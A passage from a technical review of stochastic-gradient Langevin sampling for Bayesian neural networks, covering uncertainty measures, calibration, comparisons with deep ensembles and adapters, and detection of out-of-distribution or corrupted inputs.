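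Theory gives limited support for tuned temperatures. One result in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) covers powers estimated from the data, but these powers shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so they correspond to temperatures above 1.

Researchers who publish results from a cold chain should state T, whether it applies to the prior as well as the likelihood, and the prior's variance. They should also report the minibatch size and step size, because gradient noise can make the actual temperature much higher than the nominal one, and any data augmentation, because it changes what T = 1 means. If they searched for T, they should give the range of values tried, the score used to choose among them, and final results on test data not used to choose T. A T = 1 run with the same settings shows how much of the performance depends on cooling, and a deep ensemble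 of the same size shows whether the cold samples offer anything beyond separately trained networks.

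## How do weight samples become uncertainty estimates, and how good are they?

An SGLD chain produces a new set of weights at every step, often hundreds of thousands in all, but most users can keep only 5 to 100 of them. The uncertainty estimates depend on how well those few networks represent the posterior and on how the user combines their predictions.

### From a chain to a prediction

After discarding the burn-in, the user thins the chain by saving the weights only once every so many steps. For example, *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) discarded the first 50 passes through the training data and then saved one network every 50 passes, so a run of 300 passes gave five networks.

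Thinning loses little information when successive states are similar. In the earlier example, successive states had a correlation of 0.9, and 1,000 of them were equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Keeping every 20th state leaves 50 networks, equivalent to about 39 independent ones, so storage falls by 95% while the effective sample size falls by only about a quarter.

For a new input, the prediction is p̄, the average of the class probabilities p₁, …, p_S from the S saved networks. The averaging must be done after the softmax. Suppose two networks give raw outputs of 6 and −2 in favour of class A, which correspond to probabilities of 99.8% and 11.9% and average to 56%. Averaging the raw outputs first gives 2, or a probability of 88%, which hides most of the disagreement.

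*BayesDLL* (2023), which describes a software library for Bayesian deep learning, points out that saving every sample of a large network is impractical and that a running average of the weights estimates the posterior mean. The running average takes little memory, but it gives a single network and no spread of predictions.

The number of networks limits the precision of the average. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the posterior, averaging over ten independent networks gives a standard error of about 0.09, and averaging over 100 gives 0.03. The same number of correlated samples gives a larger error.

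### Measuring disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, with the sum running over the classes c.

It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Three quantities follow from the sampled predictions:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄)
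- expected entropy = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_S)] / S
- mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy estimates the aleatoric part, and mutual information estimates the epistemic part. The table shows three cases with two networks and two classes.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
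|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction and the same predictive entropy, but the networks disagree only in the second. Mutual information measures how much we would learn, on average, about which network is right if we saw the true label. The label would nearly identify the right network in the second row but give no information about it in the first.

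Mutual information estimated from a small number of networks, S, is usually too low. The estimate of expected entropy is correct on average for any S, but the average of a few predictions is usually more lopsided than the average over the whole posterior, so its entropy is too low. For independent samples that disagree only slightly, the mutual information estimate is too low by a fraction of about 1/S, or 20% with five networks, and correlation between samples makes the shortfall larger. The estimate also can't exceed log S for any posterior.

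Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also assumes that the networks fit the data well. Networks that underfit make vague predictions even for clear images, which raises the expected entropy even though the data contain little ambiguity. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Cambridge student poster by Antorán, Liu and colleagues, attributes a variational method's large aleatoric estimate on MNIST digits to underfitting.

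For regression, each network typically outputs a mean μₛ and a noise variance σₛ². With μ̄ as the average of the means, the predictive variance is

(1/S) Σ σₛ² + (1/S) Σ (μₛ − μ̄)².

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. If two networks predict 3 and 5, each with a noise variance of 1, the average prediction is 4 and the predictive variance is 2, with each term contributing 1.

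These formulas work for any method that produces several predictions, including deep ensembles and dropout. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (MCML, 2026) describes probly, a software package that researchers at the Munich Center for Machine Learning and their collaborators used to benchmark about 20 such methods.

### Calibration and log-likelihood

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The user sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the most likely class, and computes

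ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, with the sum running over the bins b.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in a bin and n is the total. Suppose one bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90 are correct, and another has 100 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 68 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.035.

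A model can have a low ECE and still make useless predictions. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% on every image has an ECE of zero. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on both calibration and how informative the predictions are. It is the average of −log p(y | x) over the test set, where y is the correct label. The uninformative model has an NLL of log 10, or about 2.30. A model with an NLL of 0.26 gives the correct class a geometric mean probability of about 77%. Confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply, because a probability of 0.0001 for the correct class adds 9.2 to the sum being averaged.

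Both scores mostly describe ordinary inputs, since those make up most of a test set. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) explain in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that calibration can conflict with caution when data are scarce. After a single observation of class 1, the unbiased estimate of its probability is 1, whereas a Bayesian with a flat prior would estimate 2/3. The Bayesian estimate is biased in the statistical sense but far more sensible.

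A user who wants only good calibration on familiar inputs may not need sampling. Temperature scaling takes one trained network and divides its raw outputs by a single number fitted on validation data. This adds almost no computation and often removes most of the overconfidence. It cannot change the predicted class, and it cannot replace the mutual information score because it doesn't measure disagreement between models. But any sampler said to improve calibration should at least beat it.

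The expected log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual networks, a standard result used in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026). In the second row of the entropy table, one network has a loss of 0.01 and the other 4.61, whichever class is correct. Their average loss is 2.31, while the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69. This guarantee is only relative to the sampled networks, so it does not help if they are all much worse than a network trained with SGD.

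### SGLD against other methods

Fadel and colleagues' experiments include this kind of failure. They developed VIKING, a variational method, and compared it with SGLD and other methods on four image datasets. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a network with about 44,000 weights, and for the house numbers in SVHN and the photographs in CIFAR-10, a small residual network with about 272,000. IVON is the variational method that Shen and colleagues used on GPT-2, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training. The numbers are percentages of test images classified correctly:

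| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 98.6 | 88.3 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| SGLD, five samples | 99.0 | 89.9 | 69.8 | 49.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 99.2 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 91.9 |
| IVON | 98.9 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 83.5 |
| SWAG | 98.2 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 97.5 | 89.6 | 94.6 | 89.4 |
| VIKING | 99.1 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 87.7 |

SGLD improved on the single network for the two easier datasets but did much worse than every other method on the harder ones. Fadel and colleagues think their 300 passes were probably too few. In the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, whose code Fadel and colleagues used, SGLD reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 with 9,000 sampling passes, which supports this explanation. The networks and settings also differed, so run length may not be the only cause.

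The accuracies are the most reliable part of these results. SGLD also had the lowest NLL on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.316 compared with 0.410 for the single network. But the deep ensemble's NLL of 0.670 is hard to reconcile with the guarantee for averages, since its members used the single network's settings. Some of the reported calibration errors are impossible. With an accuracy of 89.8% and an average confidence of 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST, SWAG can have an ECE of at most 0.17, but the paper reports 0.725.

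In Hülskamp and colleagues' experiments, better samplers avoid the collapse but add little to a deep ensemble. They studied prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which take a whole labelled table as input and predict labels for new rows without further training. A PFN learns to do this from a practically unlimited supply of synthetic tables. With that much data, the posterior over its weights would have almost no spread, so they used a tempered posterior and chose its effective sample size.

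They trained networks with 1.5 to 9 million weights and tested them on 30 real datasets. With tables of 1,000 rows, deep ensembles of four or eight members improved the average log-likelihood by 1.7–3.1% relative to their average member. Starting a pSMILE chain from each member added at most another 0.42%, and the gain was not statistically significant for one of the four network sizes. A version of SGHMC that adapts its scale gave no reliable gain, even after an extensive search for good settings. IVON improved on its mean network by 0.2–2.5% with 1,000 rows, but not with 10,000, which was beyond the range used in training.

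The ensemble members also disagreed on the most likely class in 6–7.5% of predictions, and this rate fell only slowly as the networks got larger. Most of the useful variety in this study came from separate training runs, which sampling around one solution cannot replace.

Sampling around trained networks helped more in the image experiments of Sommer and colleagues, where pSMILE and cyclical SGLD clearly improved on the deep ensemble's log-likelihood. How a study matches computing budgets can affect such comparisons. In tests on small tabular datasets, they gave the minibatch samplers the same number of steps as a full-data sampler, and separately the same number of passes through the data. Matching steps means the minibatch samplers process less data, while matching passes can make them much slower on hardware that handles full-data steps well.

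A more accurate method can also be less well calibrated. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) compares deep ensembles with networks refined by sequential Monte Carlo, another sampling approach. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had 76.3% accuracy and the refined networks about 71%, but the refined networks had a lower ECE (0.100 compared with 0.141).

An older student poster by Antorán and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units and 100 samples per method. Its log-likelihoods, divided by the 10,000 test images, correspond to an NLL of 0.044 for dropout, 0.050 for an ensemble, 0.057 for a single network, 0.066 for preconditioned SGLD, 0.083 for SGLD and 0.110 for the variational method Bayes by Backprop. Both versions of SGLD had an error of 1.76%, compared with 1.58% for the single network, a difference of 18 images. Li and colleagues had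 reported an error of 1.40% for plain SGLD with hidden layers of the same size, so the poster's results reflect tuning as much as the methods.

### Storing and running many networks

Saving samples takes little disk space for a network of moderate size. With 11 million weights at four bytes each, one sample takes 44 megabytes and ten take 440 megabytes. Running all S sampled networks for each prediction is usually the bigger burden. A deep ensemble with S members takes the same memory and prediction time. However, SGLD may need more networks for the same precision, because neighbouring samples from a chain resemble each other, while ensemble members come from separate runs.

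These resource requirements can rule out sampling on small devices. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) recommends dropout and various kinds of ensembles for such hardware because MCMC's resource requirements grow too quickly with model size.

Distillation compresses the samples into a single network, so prediction takes a single pass. Balan and colleagues proposed a method for SGLD in 2015. After an SGLD step, the chain's current weights (the teacher) give class probabilities for a batch of inputs, and a second network (the student) takes a gradient step towards those probabilities. The student's cross-entropy loss is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so matching one sample after another has the same optimum as matching their average, and the method doesn't need to store the samples.

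Distillation loses the information about how much the weight samples disagree. A student that outputs (0.5, 0.5) could be matching either of the first two rows in the entropy table. A user who needs the mutual information would have to train the student to predict the expected entropy as well. The student also learns the teacher's average only for the kinds of input used in distillation, so its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs may be wrong even if the teacher's was good.

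PFNs take the idea further by learning to predict posterior averages for many datasets at once. Hülskamp and colleagues trained a PFN on tasks whose labels were generated by small Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, then compared its predictions with those from 24 MCMC chains per task. The chains were slightly better, mostly on inputs and dataset sizes that were rare in the PFN's training. A PFN must be retrained when the prior changes, and it replaces the posterior of a small network fitted to one table, not that of a large image or language model.

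### Sampling only some of the weights

Sampling only a few layers and fixing the rest at their trained values also saves resources. Sampling only the last layer makes prediction especially fast, because the input passes through the fixed layers once and only the last layer has to run S times. Sampling an early layer saves storage, but everything after that layer has to run again for each sample.

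Sharma and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with n outputs needs only n random biases to approximate any conditional distribution that varies continuously enough. The randomness has to enter before the final layer. If only the last layer is random, a regression network can generally produce only a limited family of output distributions, because its output is linear in that layer's weights. The proof covers only what a network can represent, so it does not show that sampling a few of the weights will give the right uncertainty.

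In one small regression problem, running HMC on the first hidden layer alone represented the uncertainty as well as running it on all the weights, and was about seven times as fast. Sharma and colleagues tested eight datasets and four inference methods, from HMC to simple variational inference, and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. The best choice of layers differed between methods, so a user has to compare several choices on validation data.

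### Adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) provides a natural set of weights to sample in a large pretrained model. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, trained on new data. If W has 4,000 rows and columns, it has 16 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 have 64,000 in total, or 250 times fewer. A user can therefore store ten sampled adapters (sets of A and B matrices) with one copy of the base model. Sampling only the adapters doesn't reduce the computation needed for prediction, because each adapter changes the model's internal activations and requires its own pass through the full network.

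*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Langevin methods on adapters for two models with about 4 billion weights each. One model answered four-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other yes-or-no questions about medical images from SLAKE. The paper's SG-LMC is a form of SGLD with a fixed step size and reduced noise.

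They also developed RA-LMC to handle occasional very large gradients, which can make SGLD's error much worse. Each step computes gradients for four examples. It finds the point with the smallest total distance to three of them, then moves from that point toward the fourth, up to a maximum distance, so that one extreme example has less influence. In the experiments, this estimate is passed to AdamW, a standard optimiser, and noise is then added.

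The table compares these two methods with several others from a published benchmark. BLoB is a variational method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight in A. All methods average ten predictions except the single adapter and temperature scaling. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 91.4 | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2 | 1.070 | 0.103 |
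| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2 | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Dropout | 91.3 | 0.545 | 0.066 | 89.4 | 0.832 | 0.098 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6 | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0 | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace | 91.9 | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4 | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.8 | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9 | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| SG-LMC | 86.7 | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9 | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1 | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6 | 0.254 | 0.051 |

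SG-LMC lost nearly five percentage points of accuracy on OpenBookQA, although its probabilities were better than the single adapter's. RA-LMC had the highest accuracy on both datasets, but the test sets are small. Its lead over the single adapter on OpenBookQA was about three of 500 questions. Temperature scaling gave most of the improvement in NLL with one adapter and one prediction per input.

The RA-LMC results are also weak evidence for posterior sampling. Sahin and colleagues multiplied the usual noise by 3×10⁻⁶ on OpenBookQA. Over all 5,000 steps, the injected noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 2×10⁻⁶ per weight, roughly a fiftieth of how far a single AdamW step can move a weight at the peak learning rate. On SLAKE the multiplier was 3×10⁻⁴, still very small. The noise also isn't rescaled the way AdamW rescales the gradient, and the runs used no explicit prior. The ten adapters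 came from ten separate runs, so RA-LMC works here much like a deep ensemble with a more robust gradient estimate. That estimate is a more likely reason for its good results than the noise.

In Sahin and colleagues' tests, leaving out a Gaussian prior made no meaningful difference, but a better choice of prior may matter. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates the prior's width before fine-tuning and reports better calibration. This prior kept the adapters close to the pretrained model, which reduced accuracy with very few training examples but made little difference from about a thousand examples on. These experiments used the Laplace approximation, so it is unclear whether samplers would benefit in the same way.

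*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the other methods, does not include SGLD, but it shows why good uncertainty estimates matter after fine-tuning. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but worsened the NLL from 1.66 to 2.61, because the model became overconfident. On several other popular datasets, the pretrained model already did nearly as well as the fine-tuned one. Samplawski and colleagues argue that on such datasets Bayesian methods amount to a very computationally demanding form of calibration, and they found temperature scaling competitive.

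Earlier work showed that the approach was feasible. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) presents a software library that turns a deep ensemble into parallel SGMCMC chains by adding the right noise to each member's updates. Its experiments include training Llama 2 adapters to learn new material without forgetting the old. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SWAG on adapters matched the calibration of the more computationally intensive Laplace approximation.

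Most recent methods for adapters avoid a Markov chain. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies variational inference in a space with as many dimensions as the adapter's rank, which adds about 1,000 parameters. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that ECE fell by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, while training took about 1.2 times the resources needed for an ordinary adapter. SGLD would need a clear advantage over such methods to justify its use, and no published comparison has shown one at this scale.

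Sampling only the adapters also leaves out a large part of the uncertainty. All the samples share the same base model, so they may all make the same mistake from its pretraining. The comparisons above use questions with a few fixed answers, which makes it easy to average the samples' probabilities. For free text, the user would have to run every sampled model at each word, or compare whole answers that may express the same idea in different words.

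On Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues found that all the methods they tested converged to similar performance as the fine-tuning set grew, which suggests that adapter uncertainty is most useful when labelled examples are scarce.

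## Do the samples reveal inputs unlike the training data?

Sampled networks have all been fitted to the same training data, so their predictions should agree on similar inputs, but the data doesn't force them to agree on other inputs. If their predictions do differ more on unfamiliar inputs, a user can detect these by computing the predictive entropy or mutual information for each new input and treating the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score exceeds a threshold. In published tests, however, classifiers sampled with SGLD and related methods have usually detected OOD inputs less well than deep ensembles.

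Energy-based models also use SGLD to generate images, but there the chain changes pixel values while the weights stay fixed.

Most tests use a network trained on one dataset and take the OOD inputs from another. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. Some studies instead use the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts, called the miss rate below.

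### Early tests on handwritten digits

Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017), in *Efficient variational Bayesian neural network ensembles for outlier detection*, used SGLD without storing any samples. They kept a running mean and variance for each weight along the chain, then drew new networks from independent Gaussians with those means and variances. Their score equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks. They classified an image as an outlier if its score was at least three standard deviations above the average for a random training batch.

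In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 200 units was trained on MNIST digits and tested with notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, as outliers. Deep ensembles did best. The SGLD method and dropout both flagged most of the letters but also many of the digits, and the SGLD method was slightly worse than dropout.

This was a weak test of SGLD. The run lasted 1,000 steps of 100 images each, less than two passes through the data, and the averages included the burn-in. With ten networks, SGLD classified only 76.1% of the digits correctly, compared with 87.0% for the deep ensemble. Its networks disagreed about 100 times less than those of the other methods, which suggests that the chain had barely spread out. A version based on Adam reached 94.1% accuracy and detected outliers better than dropout but less well than an ensemble. However, it did not sample the posterior, because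 its noise had a standard deviation equal to the learning rate, whereas SGLD needs a variance proportional to the step size.

In *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice*, Palacci and Hess (2018) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for ten passes and looked at its confidence on notMNIST, a set of letter images. They compared SGLD with two preconditioned versions, one based on RMSProp and the other on K-FAC, which also accounts for correlations between weights in the same layer. Ordinary SGD gave very confident predictions on the letters. All three Langevin methods gave less confident predictions, but so did SGD with a fixed learning rate and no injected noise.

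The injected noise was therefore unnecessary for the improvement. The preconditioned versions also had the wrong noise for posterior sampling, because Palacci and Hess rescaled the noise but not the gradient. The chains mixed poorly, and almost none of the weights had settled into a stable distribution. Palacci and Hess report only histograms of the networks' confidence on letters, with no AUROC or miss rate, so the results do not show how many letters a detector would catch for a given number of false alarms.

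### Sampling a model of the images

Generative models seem better suited than classifiers to recognising unfamiliar inputs, because they learn to describe the inputs themselves, while a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart. One common type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. It also estimates the image's likelihood. But generative models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution (OOD) images than to ordinary ones, so likelihood is an unreliable way to detect OOD images.

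Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used disagreement between models instead. They sampled the decoder's weights with SGHMC, saved one decoder after each pass through the data, and computed an image's likelihood p(x | θₘ) under each of the M saved decoders. The score is

D = 1 / (w₁² + … + w_M²), where wₘ = p(x | θₘ) / [p(x | θ₁) + … + p(x | θ_M)].

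If five decoders give the image the same likelihood, D is 5. If one decoder has a weight of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, D is about 1.08. A low D means the decoders disagree, which marks the image as OOD. D is very sensitive to differences between decoders because an image's likelihood combines hundreds of pixels. If two decoders' log-likelihoods differ by 5, their likelihoods differ by a factor of 148, and D for the pair is 1.01.

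The table gives the AUROC for three tests. In the first two columns, the OOD inputs come from a different dataset. In the last column, the models were trained on eight Fashion-MNIST classes and had to detect the other two. That column gives the average over five choices of classes.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of one model | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
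| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Five separately trained models | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| Sampled decoders | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Sampled encoders and decoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

These are the best results for SGMCMC in this area, although detecting unseen kinds of clothing remained difficult. It is less clear how much the sampler contributed, because the comparison with five separately trained models changed both the models and the way their likelihoods were combined into a score. Running the disagreement score on the separately trained models would have separated the two effects. The burn-in was also only one pass through the data, so the saved decoders may represent the posterior poorly even though their disagreement was useful.

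### Larger image classifiers

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) ran the most direct test of an SGMCMC classifier on photographs in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six out-of-distribution datasets. The average miss rate was 60.3% for cyclical SGHMC, 52.4% for a single network and 32.3% for a deep ensemble. When trained on CIFAR-100, cyclical SGHMC and the single network both missed 81.0%, and the ensemble missed 73.3%.

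On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, cyclical SGHMC was the best calibrated of the three, with an expected calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.045 for the ensemble and 0.100 for the single network. Good calibration on ordinary images is therefore poor evidence that a sampler will detect inputs unlike the training data.

Other methods that explore around several solutions have done better. The long HMC run described earlier slightly outperformed a deep ensemble. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* reports that networks refined by sequential Monte Carlo had higher AUROCs than a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, SVHN, and photographs of churches and bridges. The networks were VGG16-type and trained on CIFAR-10.

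*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles whose members are themselves Bayesian networks. Small Bayesian ensembles predicted better on in-distribution data and detected OOD inputs better than ordinary ensembles. With 10 or 20 members, they still detected OOD inputs better but predicted worse on in-distribution data. The best approximation method also varied with the dataset and the model, so a ranking from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

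### Would the exact posterior do better?

D'Angelo and Henning argue that even perfect sampling would not guarantee good OOD detection, so a sampler's poor detection may not be due to its approximation. In their example with two candidate functions, described at the start, the data rule out one function and no uncertainty remains anywhere. Whether a richer model keeps enough uncertainty on OOD inputs depends on its prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights jointly determine.

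They study this with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at two inputs. After training on inputs x₁, …, x_N, the variance of the function at a new input x is

k(x, x) − [β₁(x) k(x, x₁) + … + β_N(x) k(x, x_N)],

where the numbers βᵢ(x) depend on x and on the training inputs. With the popular RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), the first term is constant and the rest is large only near training points. For a single noise-free training point at zero and ℓ = 1, the variance is 1 − exp(−x²), which is 0.22 at x = 0.5, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data, which is what a detector needs.

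Ordinary neural networks correspond to other kernels. With suitable random priors on its weights, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and the activation function determines the kernel. For ReLU networks, the first term in the variance changes with x, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that k(x, x′) reflects the distance between x and x′. As an extreme example, doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. An exact measurement at one point therefore fixes the function at every point farther out in the same direction, so the uncertainty at all of those points is zero.

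Exact inference is possible for infinitely wide networks, so D'Angelo and Henning could rule out sampling error. When the training data came from two clusters in the plane, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network followed the data less closely than the RBF kernel's did. A network with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel. They then sampled finite-width networks with HMC, and the uncertainty resembled the infinite case even at moderate widths. In another experiment, the same network fitted the data equally well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different.

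They found the same problem with images. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images to tell two digits apart. Its highest uncertainty on a test digit was much higher than its lowest uncertainty on a Fashion-MNIST clothing image, so no threshold could separate the two sets completely. Some overlap is normal for any detector, and comparing the extremes does not show how often this one would fail.

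High uncertainty far from the data can also conflict with good predictions. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function with the RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014 and made the observed data about 58 times as probable. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the training range, because a few periods determine the rest of a periodic function. This low uncertainty is correct if the function is periodic, but it makes the uncertainty useless for detecting inputs from outside the range.

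Sampled networks could still be useful for detecting OOD inputs, but these arguments mean that a good result on one benchmark supports a particular combination of architecture, prior and data, not Bayesian inference in general. The RBF kernel is not an easy solution either, because D'Angelo and Henning expect its link with data density to weaken greatly in high dimensions. Since no collection of OOD datasets can cover everything unfamiliar, they suggest generating inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether these look like training data.

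### Corrupted images

Some unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with added noise, still have a correct label. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why averaging over the posterior can classify such images badly. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single trained network, even though HMC did better on ordinary images.

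The simplest explanation involves dead pixels, such as those in the corners of MNIST images, which are always black (zero). The first-layer weights attached to these pixels have no effect on the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and they take random values in each sampled network. Suppose noise gives 100 dead pixels a value of 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In a single trained network, weight decay has pushed these weights to zero, so noise in the corners has no effect.

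The same thing happens without black pixels if every training input satisfies the same linear equation, c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀. The corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution, and a corruption that breaks the equation lets those random weights affect the output. For convolutional layers, the same argument applies to the small image patches that each filter processes. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to MNIST images along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The single network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the directions with the most variation.

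The size of the effect depended on the corruption. Rotating or shifting a digit tends to preserve the linear relations, and the Bayesian networks remained fairly accurate under these changes. With fog or increased brightness, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior was no more accurate than random guessing on MNIST, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but not much on average.

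Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay acts on each member as it does on a single network. A short SGLD run may avoid it because weights constrained only by the prior move slowly and stay near their starting values. This slow movement cannot fully explain SGLD's advantage over HMC on corrupted images in the earlier comparison, because that SGLD run was long enough for such weights to spread out.

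Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, EmpCov, that removes the random weights. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, and ε is a small constant rather than a step size. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. EmpCov made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, although a single network was still better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

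The random weights could be useful for detection. They differ between samples, so a corruption that activates them should make the networks disagree and raise the mutual information score. A prior that suppresses them improves the predictions but removes a possible warning. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show how much detection would suffer. The periodic kernel involves a similar trade-off, and the better choice of prior depends on whether the user wants the network to handle noisy images or reject them.

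### Training on examples of outliers

Kristiadi and colleagues have a more practical explanation for Bayesian networks' poor detection results. The best non-Bayesian detectors train on examples of OOD data, and Bayesian networks usually do not. In outlier exposure, for instance, an extra loss term trains the network to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images. This lowered a single network's miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 52.4% to 22.8%, compared with 32.3% for the deep ensemble.

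They tried four ways to include outliers in the likelihood, so that a Bayesian method can use them:

- give all outliers an additional "none" class
- treat every label as a vector of probabilities, with equal probabilities for outliers
- keep ordinary labels for the training data and use probability vectors only for outliers
- turn the outlier exposure loss into a likelihood, as if each outlier appeared once with every possible label

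The "none" class generally worked best and is the easiest to justify, because it keeps the standard likelihood and only adds labelled examples. This table shows average miss rates in percent, with small ImageNet images as the training outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, "none" class | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, "none" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 53.6 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 47.4 |
| Variational inference | 65.0 | 40.9 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
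| Cyclical SGHMC | 60.3 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 43.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 17.0 | 73.3 | 44.4 |

The training outliers made far more difference than the choice between cyclical SGHMC and Laplace. It is unclear how much sampling contributed, because there is no result for a single network with a "none" class. Outlier exposure with one network did slightly better than the SGHMC version on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100, where it missed 54.0%. In a two-dimensional example, the single network became overconfident again far from both the training data and the outliers, while Laplace was less overconfident there. This gives some reason to combine the two approaches.

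Adding outliers takes about as much computation as doubling the minibatch. Finding suitable ones is harder, and Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it is unclear where to get them for specialised tasks such as medical analysis. As a substitute, they made artificial outliers by permuting and blurring the training images and changing their contrast. Using these, Laplace with a "none" class missed 26.4% of the unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10, which was still much better than ordinary training.

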